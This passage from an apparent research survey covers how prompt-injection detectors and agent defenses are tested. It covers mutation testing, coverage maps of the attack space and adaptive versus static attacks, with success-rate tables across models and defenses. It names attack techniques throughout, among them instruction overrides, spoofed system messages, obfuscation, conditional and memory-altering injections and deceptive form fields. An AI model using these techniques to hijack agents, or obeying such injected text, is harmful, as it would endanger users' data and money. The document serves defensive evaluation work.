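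The wording around an injection affected how models failed. Across all 48 configurations, models executed an average of 12.0% of plain injections. When the injection followed text that imitated a finished answer, they executed 37.0% and ignored 18.5%. When it included an instruction to disregard earlier instructions, they ignored 27.8%. A mutation test that counted only executed injections would miss the failures counted as ignored.

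The same problem appeared in 252 tests of agents, in which the injections arrived through tool outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, so all three had a security score of 100%. Their fidelity scores were 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1%.

Deleting suspicious text is sometimes the right choice. Hermon and colleagues suppose that a passage is unsafe with probability α, that processing an unsafe passage costs C_sec, and that deleting a safe one costs C_fid. Deletion then has the lower expected cost when:

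α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

The same deletion can be correct in one application and a failure in another, depending on how harmful each kind of error is. If a hijacked payment is 99 times as bad as a lost sentence, an agent should delete any sentence with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. The threshold rises to 90% for a translation tool if losing a sentence is nine times as bad as a hijack.

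Further training can reduce the conflict. Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model to prefer processing an injection as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over executing it. On editing, a task left out of the training, the model ignored 16.8% of injections, down from 53.5%, and still executed about 1%.

### When labels and actions settle the question

Testers of injection defenses often have two advantages that LEST lacked: a detector gives a clear verdict, and a program can often check whether the model carried out the injected request.

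When testing a detector, the tester only needs to determine whether the mutant is still an attack. If the mutation cannot remove the injected request, the mutant keeps the seed's label. Changing text to lower case normally meets this condition, as does presenting the same web page in another format that still contains the injection. A language model can remove the request when it rewrites an attack, so the tester still has to check the rewritten attacks, especially those the detector missed.

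An agent's observed action can show both that the mutant still worked as an attack and that the defense failed to stop it. For example, if an agent sends money to an attacker's account but never does so on the same task without the injection, we can draw both conclusions without interpreting the wording of the mutant or the response.

The result is harder to interpret when the agent does not take the injected action. The agent may have handled the injection correctly or deleted useful text, or a tool may have broken. Rewriting may also have made the attack too weak to work, as it often did in Biswas's experiment. Checks on actions can therefore reliably count confirmed failures, but they don't show how many of the remaining mutants were fair tests. Dividing the failures by all mutants could make the defense look stronger than it is.

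Neither advantage helps much when the attacker wants to change what the user reads, for example by altering one fact in a summary. There may be no suspicious tool call, and a rewritten injection may ask for a slightly different change. The tester then has to judge both the request and the result from text, as LEST does.

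## How much of the attack space a set of mutations covers

A tester can always reword an attack once more, so mutation has no natural stopping point. Software testers use a test adequacy criterion to decide when to stop. The criterion sets requirements for a thorough test and usually gives a score between 0 and 1. Examples are statement coverage, which is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes, and the program mutation score.

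These scores measure coverage of a finite list, such as the statements in a program, the faults planted in it or, for LEST, the safety claims in developers' documents. There is no complete list of the ways to write a prompt injection, so a tester can instead count the relations applied to each seed, or sort attacks into types and count how many types the test includes.

### Counting the relations applied to each seed

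Fu and colleagues point out that ordinary criteria ignore metamorphic relations. A test could run every statement in a program but check the outputs against only one weak relation. Their k-MR coverage criterion starts from an ordinary criterion, which sets the requirements for the seeds. For each requirement, the tester must then pair at least one seed that meets it with at least k different relations. The degree of adequacy is:

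adequacy = (1 / number of requirements) × Σ min(1, m/k)

The sum runs over the requirements. For each requirement, m is the largest number of relations applied to any single seed that meets it, or 0 if no seed does.

Fu and colleagues want the k relations to expect different things of the outputs. A detector test could use three such relations. After rewording, the detector should still flag the attack. After the tester deletes the injected request, it should stop flagging the text. After the tester adds a second injection, its score should not fall. In this invented example, the requirements are four goals that an attacker might have:

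| Attacker's goal | Seed | Relations applied | Contribution if k = 2 | Contribution if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal data | A | Reword, delete | 1 | 2/3 |
| Steal data | B | Reword | Not counted, because A has more | Not counted |
| Reveal the system prompt | C | Reword, delete, add | 1 | 1 |
| Change a fact in a summary | D | Reword | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Send money | None | None | 0 | 0 |

The adequacy is 62.5% (2.5 out of 4) if k is 2, and 50% if k is 3. Fifty more rewordings of seed C would not change either figure, because they would all check the same relation. By the same standard, the eight changes that Oblakov and colleagues made to harmful requests count as one relation, because the detector should flag every changed request.

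### What the experiments found

Fu and colleagues tested the criterion on seven programs. Four handle business tasks such as charging for airline baggage, two split text into tokens, and one is grep, which searches text for patterns. The researchers planted 3,229 faults, not counting equivalent program mutants, and measured how many each set of tests detected.

They combined k-MR coverage with five ordinary criteria. Two were statement coverage and branch coverage, which requires the tests to take every branch in the code. The other three came from the program's specification and required increasingly complete combinations of input conditions.

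For every program and criterion, the average share of faults detected rose with k, but by less with each increase. The gains largely levelled off at k = 2 with the strictest criterion and at about k = 3 with the other four. The researchers tried no value above 4 because three of the programs, including grep with its 25,168 identified relations, offered at most four different kinds of expected output relationship.

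Sets of tests with higher adequacy scores also detected more faults. But the researchers raised the scores by adding seeds and relations, so part of the improvement may come from running more tests. The strictest criterion needed roughly five to ten times as many test pairs as the next strictest.

The experiments also exposed a real fault in one of the token-splitting programs, which failed to check whether a string had a closing quotation mark. Researchers had used the program in many earlier studies, but nobody had noticed the fault for more than a decade.

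The best values of k came from conventional programs, so they provide little guidance on how many relations a detector needs. There are also fewer relations to choose from for a detector, because it outputs only a single verdict or score.

### Why k replaces a complete list

Fu and colleagues considered the more direct approach of listing every necessary property of a program and requiring the relations to cover the list. They rejected it because they believe nobody can effectively find all the properties. They don't prove this, but the sine function makes it plausible. The identity sin(x + 2πn) = sin x alone gives infinitely many relations, one for each whole number n.

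The number k is therefore a practical minimum. A score of 100% means the tester applied k different relations wherever the criterion required them, but a fault that violates only some other relation could remain. Fu and colleagues also allow a tester to stop below 100% if the seeds meet every requirement and the tester can't find another useful relation.

### Counting activated neurons

It is also hard to set requirements for the seeds used to test a detector. A neural network runs almost the same code on every input, so statement coverage is a poor measure of how thorough the tests are. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. In three networks, 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons, suggesting that much of each network remained untested.

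Later studies questioned whether activating more neurons makes a better test. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier tests had probably found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, not because they reached high coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared eight coverage measures with robustness in 100 image classifiers. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one measure of robustness and no significant correlation with another. Retraining the classifiers on tests that raised coverage did not reliably make them more robust.

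*Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that tests generated to raise neuron coverage detected fewer defects and looked less natural. Researchers have since proposed refinements, and *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews one of them.

Neuron coverage is easy to calculate and has an obvious maximum, but neither property makes it a good guide to robustness. Likewise, a count of attack types is useful for judging a test only if tests that include more types expose more weaknesses.

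### A map of how attackers build injections

Damianakis and Psounis call their map of the attack space PIAtlas. To build it, they merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Its six classes match the six parts of an attack's construction, the text that an attacker builds around the request:

- **Instruction manipulation**, such as telling the model to disregard earlier instructions
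- **Structural spoofing**, such as faking a system message
- **Obfuscation**, such as encoding or rewording the text
- **Social engineering**, such as claiming that the request is urgent
- **Scenario framing**, such as placing the request in a fictional world
- **Output coercion**, such as forbidding a refusal

One attack can belong to several classes. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 8,663 attack templates, about 2% of the collection. Of these, 4,663 came from thirteen benchmarks, and the other 4,000 were a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which contestants attacked a simulated email assistant. One of the researchers labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels agreed closely.

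Instruction manipulation appeared in 99% of the templates from both groups. The other classes were much less evenly represented:

| Source | Templates | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 36 | 94% | 8% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 82% | 9% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| ASB | 2,000 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
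| InjecAgent | 105 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| All thirteen benchmarks | 4,663 | 35% | 5% | 29% | 14% | 8% |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 76% | 69% | 67% | 4% | 12% |

Researchers often use the benchmarks in the first four rows to test defenses for agents. None of the four contains scenario framing, and output coercion appears in only one template, from InjecAgent. ASB has by far the most templates of the four but covers only two classes.

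Damianakis and Psounis count a class as covered if it appears in at least 5% of a benchmark's templates. AgentDojo covers four of the six classes by this rule, but it has only three obfuscation templates, and AgentDyn has one. A detector could do well on these few examples and still miss most obfuscated attacks.

The LLMail-Inject contestants faced working defenses and could revise their attacks. They used structural spoofing and social engineering about twice as often as the benchmarks do, and obfuscation about thirteen times as often. These figures count attempts, most of which failed, so a popular class was not necessarily an effective one. The sample also comes from a single competition with one kind of application, and Damianakis and Psounis want other researchers to repeat the comparison elsewhere.

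Mutation could partly close the gap in obfuscation. PIAtlas classifies misspelling, encoding, translating and rewording an attack as obfuscation, and these are the changes most published mutation tests make. A tester who applied all of them to AgentDojo would have many more obfuscated attacks but still none that uses a fictional scenario. To cover the missing classes, the tester would have to keep only the request and rewrite the text around it, or start with other seeds.

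### Whether small changes stay close to known attacks

The space of possible texts is too large to search at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ sequences of 50 tokens, and very few of them are working injections. Damianakis and Psounis argue that a search through small changes to known attacks is too narrow, because it stays close to those attacks.

One conjecture is that successful attacks with the same construction form a dense region, where paraphrasing one attack produces another. Gaps with few successful attacks would separate these regions, and small changes would rarely cross them. If so, a thousand paraphrases of one seed would explore a single region, while a few seeds from each class would reach many more.

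To look for such regions, Damianakis and Psounis converted the 4,663 benchmark templates into embeddings and grouped similar ones without using the construction labels. They measured how well the groups matched those labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.36 for an ordinary embedding model and 0.51 when they instructed the same model to represent how each attack was built. Grouping the templates by benchmark scored 0.40.

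Another of their results fits the conjecture less well. Pairs of templates from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques landed in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. The groups therefore partly reflect each benchmark's writing style.

The experiment also included templates whether or not they worked, although the conjecture concerns successful attacks. It measured how similar existing attacks are, which doesn't show how much mutation can change an attack. A language model can change an attack's construction in one rewrite, and a tool such as PromptFuzz can repeatedly mutate its own mutants. Damianakis and Psounis suggest comparing mutation guided by the six classes with unguided mutation, but they have not yet reported that experiment. The claim that small changes stay close to known attacks remains a conjecture.

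### A map that includes the user's task

Chang and colleagues classify an injection together with the user's task and the system that receives it. Their map has nine dimensions, each with two categories:

| Dimension | Simpler category | More demanding category |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Fragmentation | One text contains the whole attack | Several texts combine to form it |
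| Visibility | The user can see it | Hidden from the user |
| Interpretability | A person can read it directly | A person must decode or translate it |
| Condition | Always applies | Applies only if something happens |
| Agent's memory | Unchanged | Changed, so that later tasks are affected |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of actions or answers |
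| User's task | Disrupted | Completed as well |

The more demanding categories need extra work from the attacker or extra features in the system, but they aren't always harder to detect. For example, a detector that reads a page's full code can find text hidden from the user.

Nine dimensions with two categories each give 2⁹ = 512 full combinations. Chang and colleagues considered these too many to cover exhaustively, so they examined the dimensions two at a time. Each of the 36 pairs of dimensions has four combinations of categories, for a total of 144. Together, the nine benchmarks they studied left 19 of the 144 untested (13.2%), including 15 of the 36 that combine two demanding categories (41.7%).

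The same benchmarks therefore have either 87% or 58% coverage, depending on which combinations a reader considers important. Even complete coverage of the pairs would leave large gaps. If every combination is possible, six well-chosen attacks could cover all 144 pairs but leave 506 of the 512 full combinations untested.

The difference between the two maps is greater still, because they do not count the same things:

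| | PIAtlas | Nine dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one case | An attack template without its request | An injection with its user task and system |
| AgentDojo | 36 templates | 949 combinations of user task and attacker's goal |
| LLMail-Inject | 4,000 sampled templates | 4 scenarios |

LLMail-Inject covers five of the six classes on PIAtlas because contestants found many ways to phrase and disguise their attacks. On the other map, its 208,095 distinct attacks fall into four scenarios because the contestants all had the same few goals and attacked the same assistant. A claim that a test covers most of the attack space therefore means little without specifying which map was used.

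Mutation operators also cover less of the second map. An ordinary paraphrase usually changes none of the nine dimensions. Encoding an attack changes only one, interpretability, so Chang and colleagues consider a shortage of encoded attacks easy to fix. But attacks that wait for a condition, alter the agent's memory or combine several texts usually require a new test environment or a redesigned benchmark.

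They also tested whether filling some of the gaps exposes new weaknesses. They took 40 AgentDojo cases and had a language model turn each into an attack that was conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at content. None of the original attacks succeeded against any of the six configurations they tested. The new ones succeeded as follows:

| Configuration | Successful new attacks (of 40) |
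|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna without a defense | 7 |
| With MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour on the real task and a masked one | 8 |
| With a small DeBERTa detector | 3 |
| With PromptArmor, which has a language model find and remove injections | 3 |
| With CaMeL | 1 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, a different model | 7 |

This is some evidence that coverage on this map matters, whereas studies of neuron coverage found none for their measure. But 40 cases are too few to rank the defenses, and the researchers had picked a model that resisted all the original attacks, so any success would look like a new weakness. The new cases also aren't mutants in the metamorphic sense, because the language model could change the attacker's aim and even the user's task. A different result for a new case therefore doesn't violate a relation, and the new cases work better as new seeds.

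### Attacks that contain no command

Most seeds are commands, such as an order to send a file. Rewording a command usually produces another command, so mutating these seeds may never produce an attack that works without one. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much difference this makes.

They collected 991 malicious texts from published attacks on web agents. Two people checked each text and agreed that 601 contained an explicit instruction. The other 390 came from two attacks. One subtly alters a product image so that the model describing it writes a caption that serves the attacker. The other adds a form field to a web page to make the agent enter the user's personal details. Both attacks also produced some texts with explicit instructions, which allows a comparison within each. These are the shares that three detectors flagged:

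| Detector | Captions with an instruction (94) | Captions without (204) | Form text with an instruction (62) | Form text without (186) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 40.4% | 0% | 91.9% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 12.8% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 9.6% | 0% | 98.4% | 0% |

Only 17 of the 390 texts without an explicit instruction (4%) were flagged by even one of the benchmark's five text detectors, compared with 288 of the 601 texts with such an instruction (48%).

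But an explicit instruction did not guarantee detection. The 601 texts include 216 from fake pop-up windows, and the five detectors together caught only three of those. Liu and colleagues attribute this to other text in the pop-ups that obscured the instruction.

Whether a detector should flag all 390 is also debatable, because many could be benign under Meta's rule that an attack must explicitly try to override earlier instructions. The benchmark measures only detection, so it doesn't show how many of these texts would have misled an agent. But a developer securing a web agent needs to know that these detectors provide almost no protection against such attacks.

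Liu and colleagues also rewrote 84 malicious forum posts and issue reports by hand, removing the explicit instructions but keeping the attacker's intent. PromptArmor's detection rate fell to 36%, from an original rate they give as 70% in one place and 61% in another.

This shows that mutation can make a command less explicit if the tester designs it to. Replacing words with synonyms, changing the spelling or translating the text would not have done that.

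Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on half of the texts from one attack at a time. When trained on the malicious posts and reports, it caught 90% of the remaining ones but none of the texts from other attacks. This would fit large gaps between different kinds of attack, although these texts also differ in format and origin. A tester who mutated only the posts could therefore wrongly conclude that this classifier was robust, and would need to include a deceptive form field among the seeds to discover that it misses other attacks.

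## Predefined mutations and attackers that adapt

In tests such as MTTM and the one for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the tester chooses the mutations in advance. A real attacker whose first attempts fail can try something else. An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to how the defense behaves.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, uses a broader definition. It calls an attack adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defense is complete and uses knowledge of how the defense works. By this definition, an attacker can adapt without feedback. If the developer then changes the defense, the attacker has to adapt again, whereas a predefined set of mutants stays the same.

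### Why a fixed set gives no upper limit

For one seed, let M be the mutants that the tester prepared, and let A be all the texts an attacker could write that make the same request. Let s(x) be 1 if the text x gets past the defense and 0 if it doesn't. Because M is only a part of A:

max s(x) over M ≤ max s(x) over A

If any mutant in M gets through, both sides equal 1, and the tester has found a weakness that an attacker could use. If none gets through, the left side is 0 but the right side could still be 1, so testing with a predefined set can't rule out that a determined attacker would succeed.

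Adding more mutants raises the chance of finding a failure only slowly when failures are rare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker doesn't have to choose inputs at random.

An adaptive search also tries only part of A, so failing to find an attack doesn't prove that a defense is secure. But an adaptive search is more likely than predefined mutations to find rare failures because it uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next ones.

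### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers first learned this lesson from adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer, typically photographs with changes too small to alter what a person sees. Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide because other researchers had quickly broken most of the proposed defenses. They describe robustness as a negative goal, since a defense is effective only if no attack can bypass it. They call resistance to attacks not adapted to the defense "necessary but not sufficient".

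Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defenses were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them.

Many of the original evaluations reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without adjusting it to the new one, so the attack in a test called adaptive could still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defense requires its own adjustments.

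Attacks on text are harder to define than attacks on images. Tests of image classifiers usually limit how far an attacker may change the picture, which gives a precise set of permitted inputs, but no such limit applies to the wording of an injection. Injections are more like malware, where, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the altered program only has to keep its harmful behaviour.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

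### Static and adaptive results in AutoDojo

AutoDojo automates adaptive testing for agents. Ma and colleagues used it to evaluate ten defenses with five language models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. These tasks gave 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The static test used one hand-written attack from AgentDojo. In the adaptive test, a language model wrote new injections for the same goals on a small budget, and its only feedback was how often each one succeeded.

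Earlier sections did not describe some of the ten defenses. "Reminder" puts a warning before each tool output, and DataFilter is a language model that removes injected instructions from tool outputs. Progent and DRIFT restrict the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request. ROPE blocks a tool call if it contains a sensitive value, such as an account number, that came from untrusted content.

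These results are for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The last column is the share of user tasks the agent completed when there was no injection.

| Defense | Family | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt-level | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt-level | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
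| Prompt Guard 2 | Filter-based | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter-based | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Filter-based | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter-based | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | System-level | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | System-level | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

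The static test would have misled a developer choosing between these defenses. PIGuard tied with CaMeL for first place and seemed safer than Progent, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than three times as often against PIGuard as against Progent.

The size of the gap depended on the model. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0.0% to only 4.6%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time even without a defense, so a low rate with that model is weak evidence that the defense works.

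The adaptive attack did worse than the static one in 13 of the 50 combinations of defense and model. The largest drop was for Spotlighting with Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 54.5% to 36.2%. This was partly because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written injections, even when an existing one worked better. A real attacker could use either, so the higher rate is the better estimate of the risk. The new injections were also subtler and therefore less forceful as instructions, which was a disadvantage when the defense was too weak to stop a blunt command.

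### What protection cost, and why restricting actions worked better

Several of the defenses that stopped the static attack also reduced the number of user tasks the agent completed. With PIGuard, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.9% of the tasks instead of 66.7%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 45.6% instead of 89.5%. Ma and colleagues explain that filters such as PIGuard and ProtectAI-v2 remove harmless content that the agent needs. CaMeL had the best security overall, but GPT-4o-mini completed only 26.3% of the tasks with it.

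Progent and ROPE did better with GPT-4o-mini, reducing task completion on AgentDojo by 3.5 and 7.1 percentage points, though each reduced it by more than 10 points with at least one other model. With Progent, the drop was much larger on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of those tasks without a defense, 43.3% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent.

Rewording an injection has less effect on defenses that limit the agent's actions. DRIFT is a partial exception because it also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, so it works partly like a filter. The adaptive attack at least doubled the success rate against DRIFT on all five models.

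The comparison may slightly favour some of these defenses. Ma and colleagues used a cheaper auxiliary model to develop the attacks on Progent and DRIFT than they used in the final test, so attacks developed on the final configuration might have succeeded more often. Most of the team also helped develop ROPE.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent separately. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. The adaptive attack may have done worse because it was weak. The paper describes its comparison with other kinds of defense as suggestive rather than conclusive, because it tried only one hand-made attack.

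The user's task also affected the results. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the action and all its details, such as a change of address, and in 54.2% of cases where the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but it fits the explanation that an injection can look less like a command when the user has already told the agent to follow the document.

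### How large the gap is in other tests

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defenses. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, at 11.5 percentage points.

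Chen and colleagues found a much larger gap when they adapted injections from BrowseSafe++ to particular browser agents. Injections that originally succeeded on a few percent of tasks reached success rates of up to 95.41% after adaptation. This experiment measured whether agents followed the injections, not whether detectors flagged them.

All three tests compared adaptive attacks with fixed attacks, not with a broad set of predefined mutations. AutoDojo's static test, for example, used only one attack, and a good set of mutations might have exposed some of PIGuard's weaknesses without any search. *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (2026) saved all its mutants before testing a model's resistance to them. It treats its results as an upper bound on that resistance and recommends comparing predefined and live attacks to measure how much the predefined ones miss.

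### How reliable automated attackers are as a measure

An adaptive attack is a useful measure only if it is strong and gives consistent results. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran automated attacks on 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDojo in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The agents had no added defenses, so differences between attacks on the same model mainly reflect the attacker.

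The choice of attacker made a large difference. In their most successful method, one language model writes injections and another judges how well they work. They used it to look for injections that would succeed across many tasks:

| Target model | Success with GPT-5-mini as attacker | Success with GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

A tester who used only the weaker attacker would have concluded that GPT-5 was almost immune.

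Repeating the search also mattered. The 4.7% is an average over four separate searches and six trials of each resulting injection, but at least one search succeeded for 30.0% of the task combinations. Another version of the attack, which wrote a separate injection for each combination, had nearly the same average (4.5%) but succeeded at least once for only about 14% of the combinations.

Some apparent resistance came from the attacker's refusals. In one setup with GPT-5-mini, about 47% of the outcomes were empty injections or refusals to write one, and changes to the setup reduced this to about 23%. A tester who counts these cases as failed attacks will overestimate the target's robustness.

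The judge was also unreliable. When it predicted that an attack had succeeded, it was right only 52.3% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 29.4% for GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues measured final success by checking the agent's actions, so these errors did not directly inflate the scores, but they could have misdirected the search.

Reusing successful attacks on another model doesn't solve the problem, because attacks that work on one model can fail on another. Hofer and colleagues optimised injections for Qwen3-4B. The injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

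AutoDojo's results vary in similar ways. Against DataFilter, the best of four earlier adaptive attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time on the same small budget, compared with 12.6% for the static attack and 33.4% for AutoDojo's. Giving AutoDojo more information, including PIGuard's scores, lowered its success rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it began writing injections that passed the filter but were less effective as instructions. Ma and colleagues ran each main test only once, so small differences in success rate may be due to chance.

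An attacker that learns from its successes can fail because it never finds a first one. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, tried an automated attacker of this kind, but for most combinations of model and defense it had no successes to learn from. The paper states that a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to static attacks.

A score from an adaptive attack may also become outdated as attackers improve. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 simulated tasks and found that every target model was less resistant to a more capable attacker. They also tricked models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks.

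### The case for predefined mutations

Predefined mutations avoid much of this variation. A tester can run the same mutants on every version of a detector and see whether an update made it better or worse.

Adaptive tests are much harder to repeat. According to Kurakin and colleagues, researchers can reproduce almost none of the published adaptive attackers when a new model comes out, because most teams withhold their code or attacker models to prevent misuse. The only reproducible open-source attacker Kurakin's team found had very little success, even against older models.

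Predefined mutations also make comparisons fairer. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) warns that researchers who write or adapt attacks themselves may attack some defenses harder than others. The paper used the same automated attacker throughout to reduce this risk, but acknowledges that the attacker may have unknown biases. Testing every defense on identical mutants avoids the problem and lets the tester compare two detectors' verdicts on each text.

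Perhaps the greatest advantage of a predefined mutation is that it can show what caused a miss. If a detector flags a seed but misses the same text in capital letters, the capitals caused the miss, and the developer knows what to fix. An adaptive attack may change the wording, format and stated reason at once. AutoDojo showed that injections could get past PIGuard, but a developer can't tell from its success rate which of those changes mattered.

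This advantage depends on the mutation operator. Changing letter case isolates one feature, whereas a language model's paraphrase may change several. A tester can also apply the same operators to benign texts to check whether the mutations cause false alarms, which a search for successful attacks doesn't measure.

### The case against them

A developer can train a detector on any published mutation operator. MTTM's classifier caught nearly all altered messages after retraining on the same kinds of change, and five of the eight changes in the HiveTraceGuard-Pro test had also appeared in training. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defense on the attack it was trained on will probably overestimate its robustness, even if that attack is the strongest known. They add that many nearly identical attacks are less useful than a few different ones.

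Developers may inflate the score unintentionally, because published mutants can end up in the public datasets they use for training. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that training on attacks remains brittle when the examples cover too few strategies. A detector could therefore learn to catch every published mutant and remain just as vulnerable to other attacks.

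A developer can't permanently protect a detector from an adaptive attacker by training it on past injections. Ma and colleagues point out that a detector retrained on AutoDojo's injections would face a new search for injections that still got through. However, they have released a library of injections from earlier searches. Testing a detector only on that library means using a fixed set of injections, which developers can train on.

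Publishing a predefined set of operators makes tests repeatable and comparable, but it also makes the operators easier to train on. Keeping some of them secret would make that harder, but would prevent other researchers from repeating the test.

People may also mistake a good score for robustness, as they did with fixed benchmarks. *PIDS-Bench* states that its attacker receives no feedback and doesn't adapt, but someone who sees only a detector's score may not know this. A large number of mutants could make the mistake more likely, because catching 50,000 mutants sounds more impressive than catching 500 attacks, even if all 50,000 come from the same few operators.

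Adaptive attacks share one limitation with mutation. *On Task, Off Track* observes that searching for better ways to achieve one outcome doesn't show whether a system would resist attempts to achieve another.
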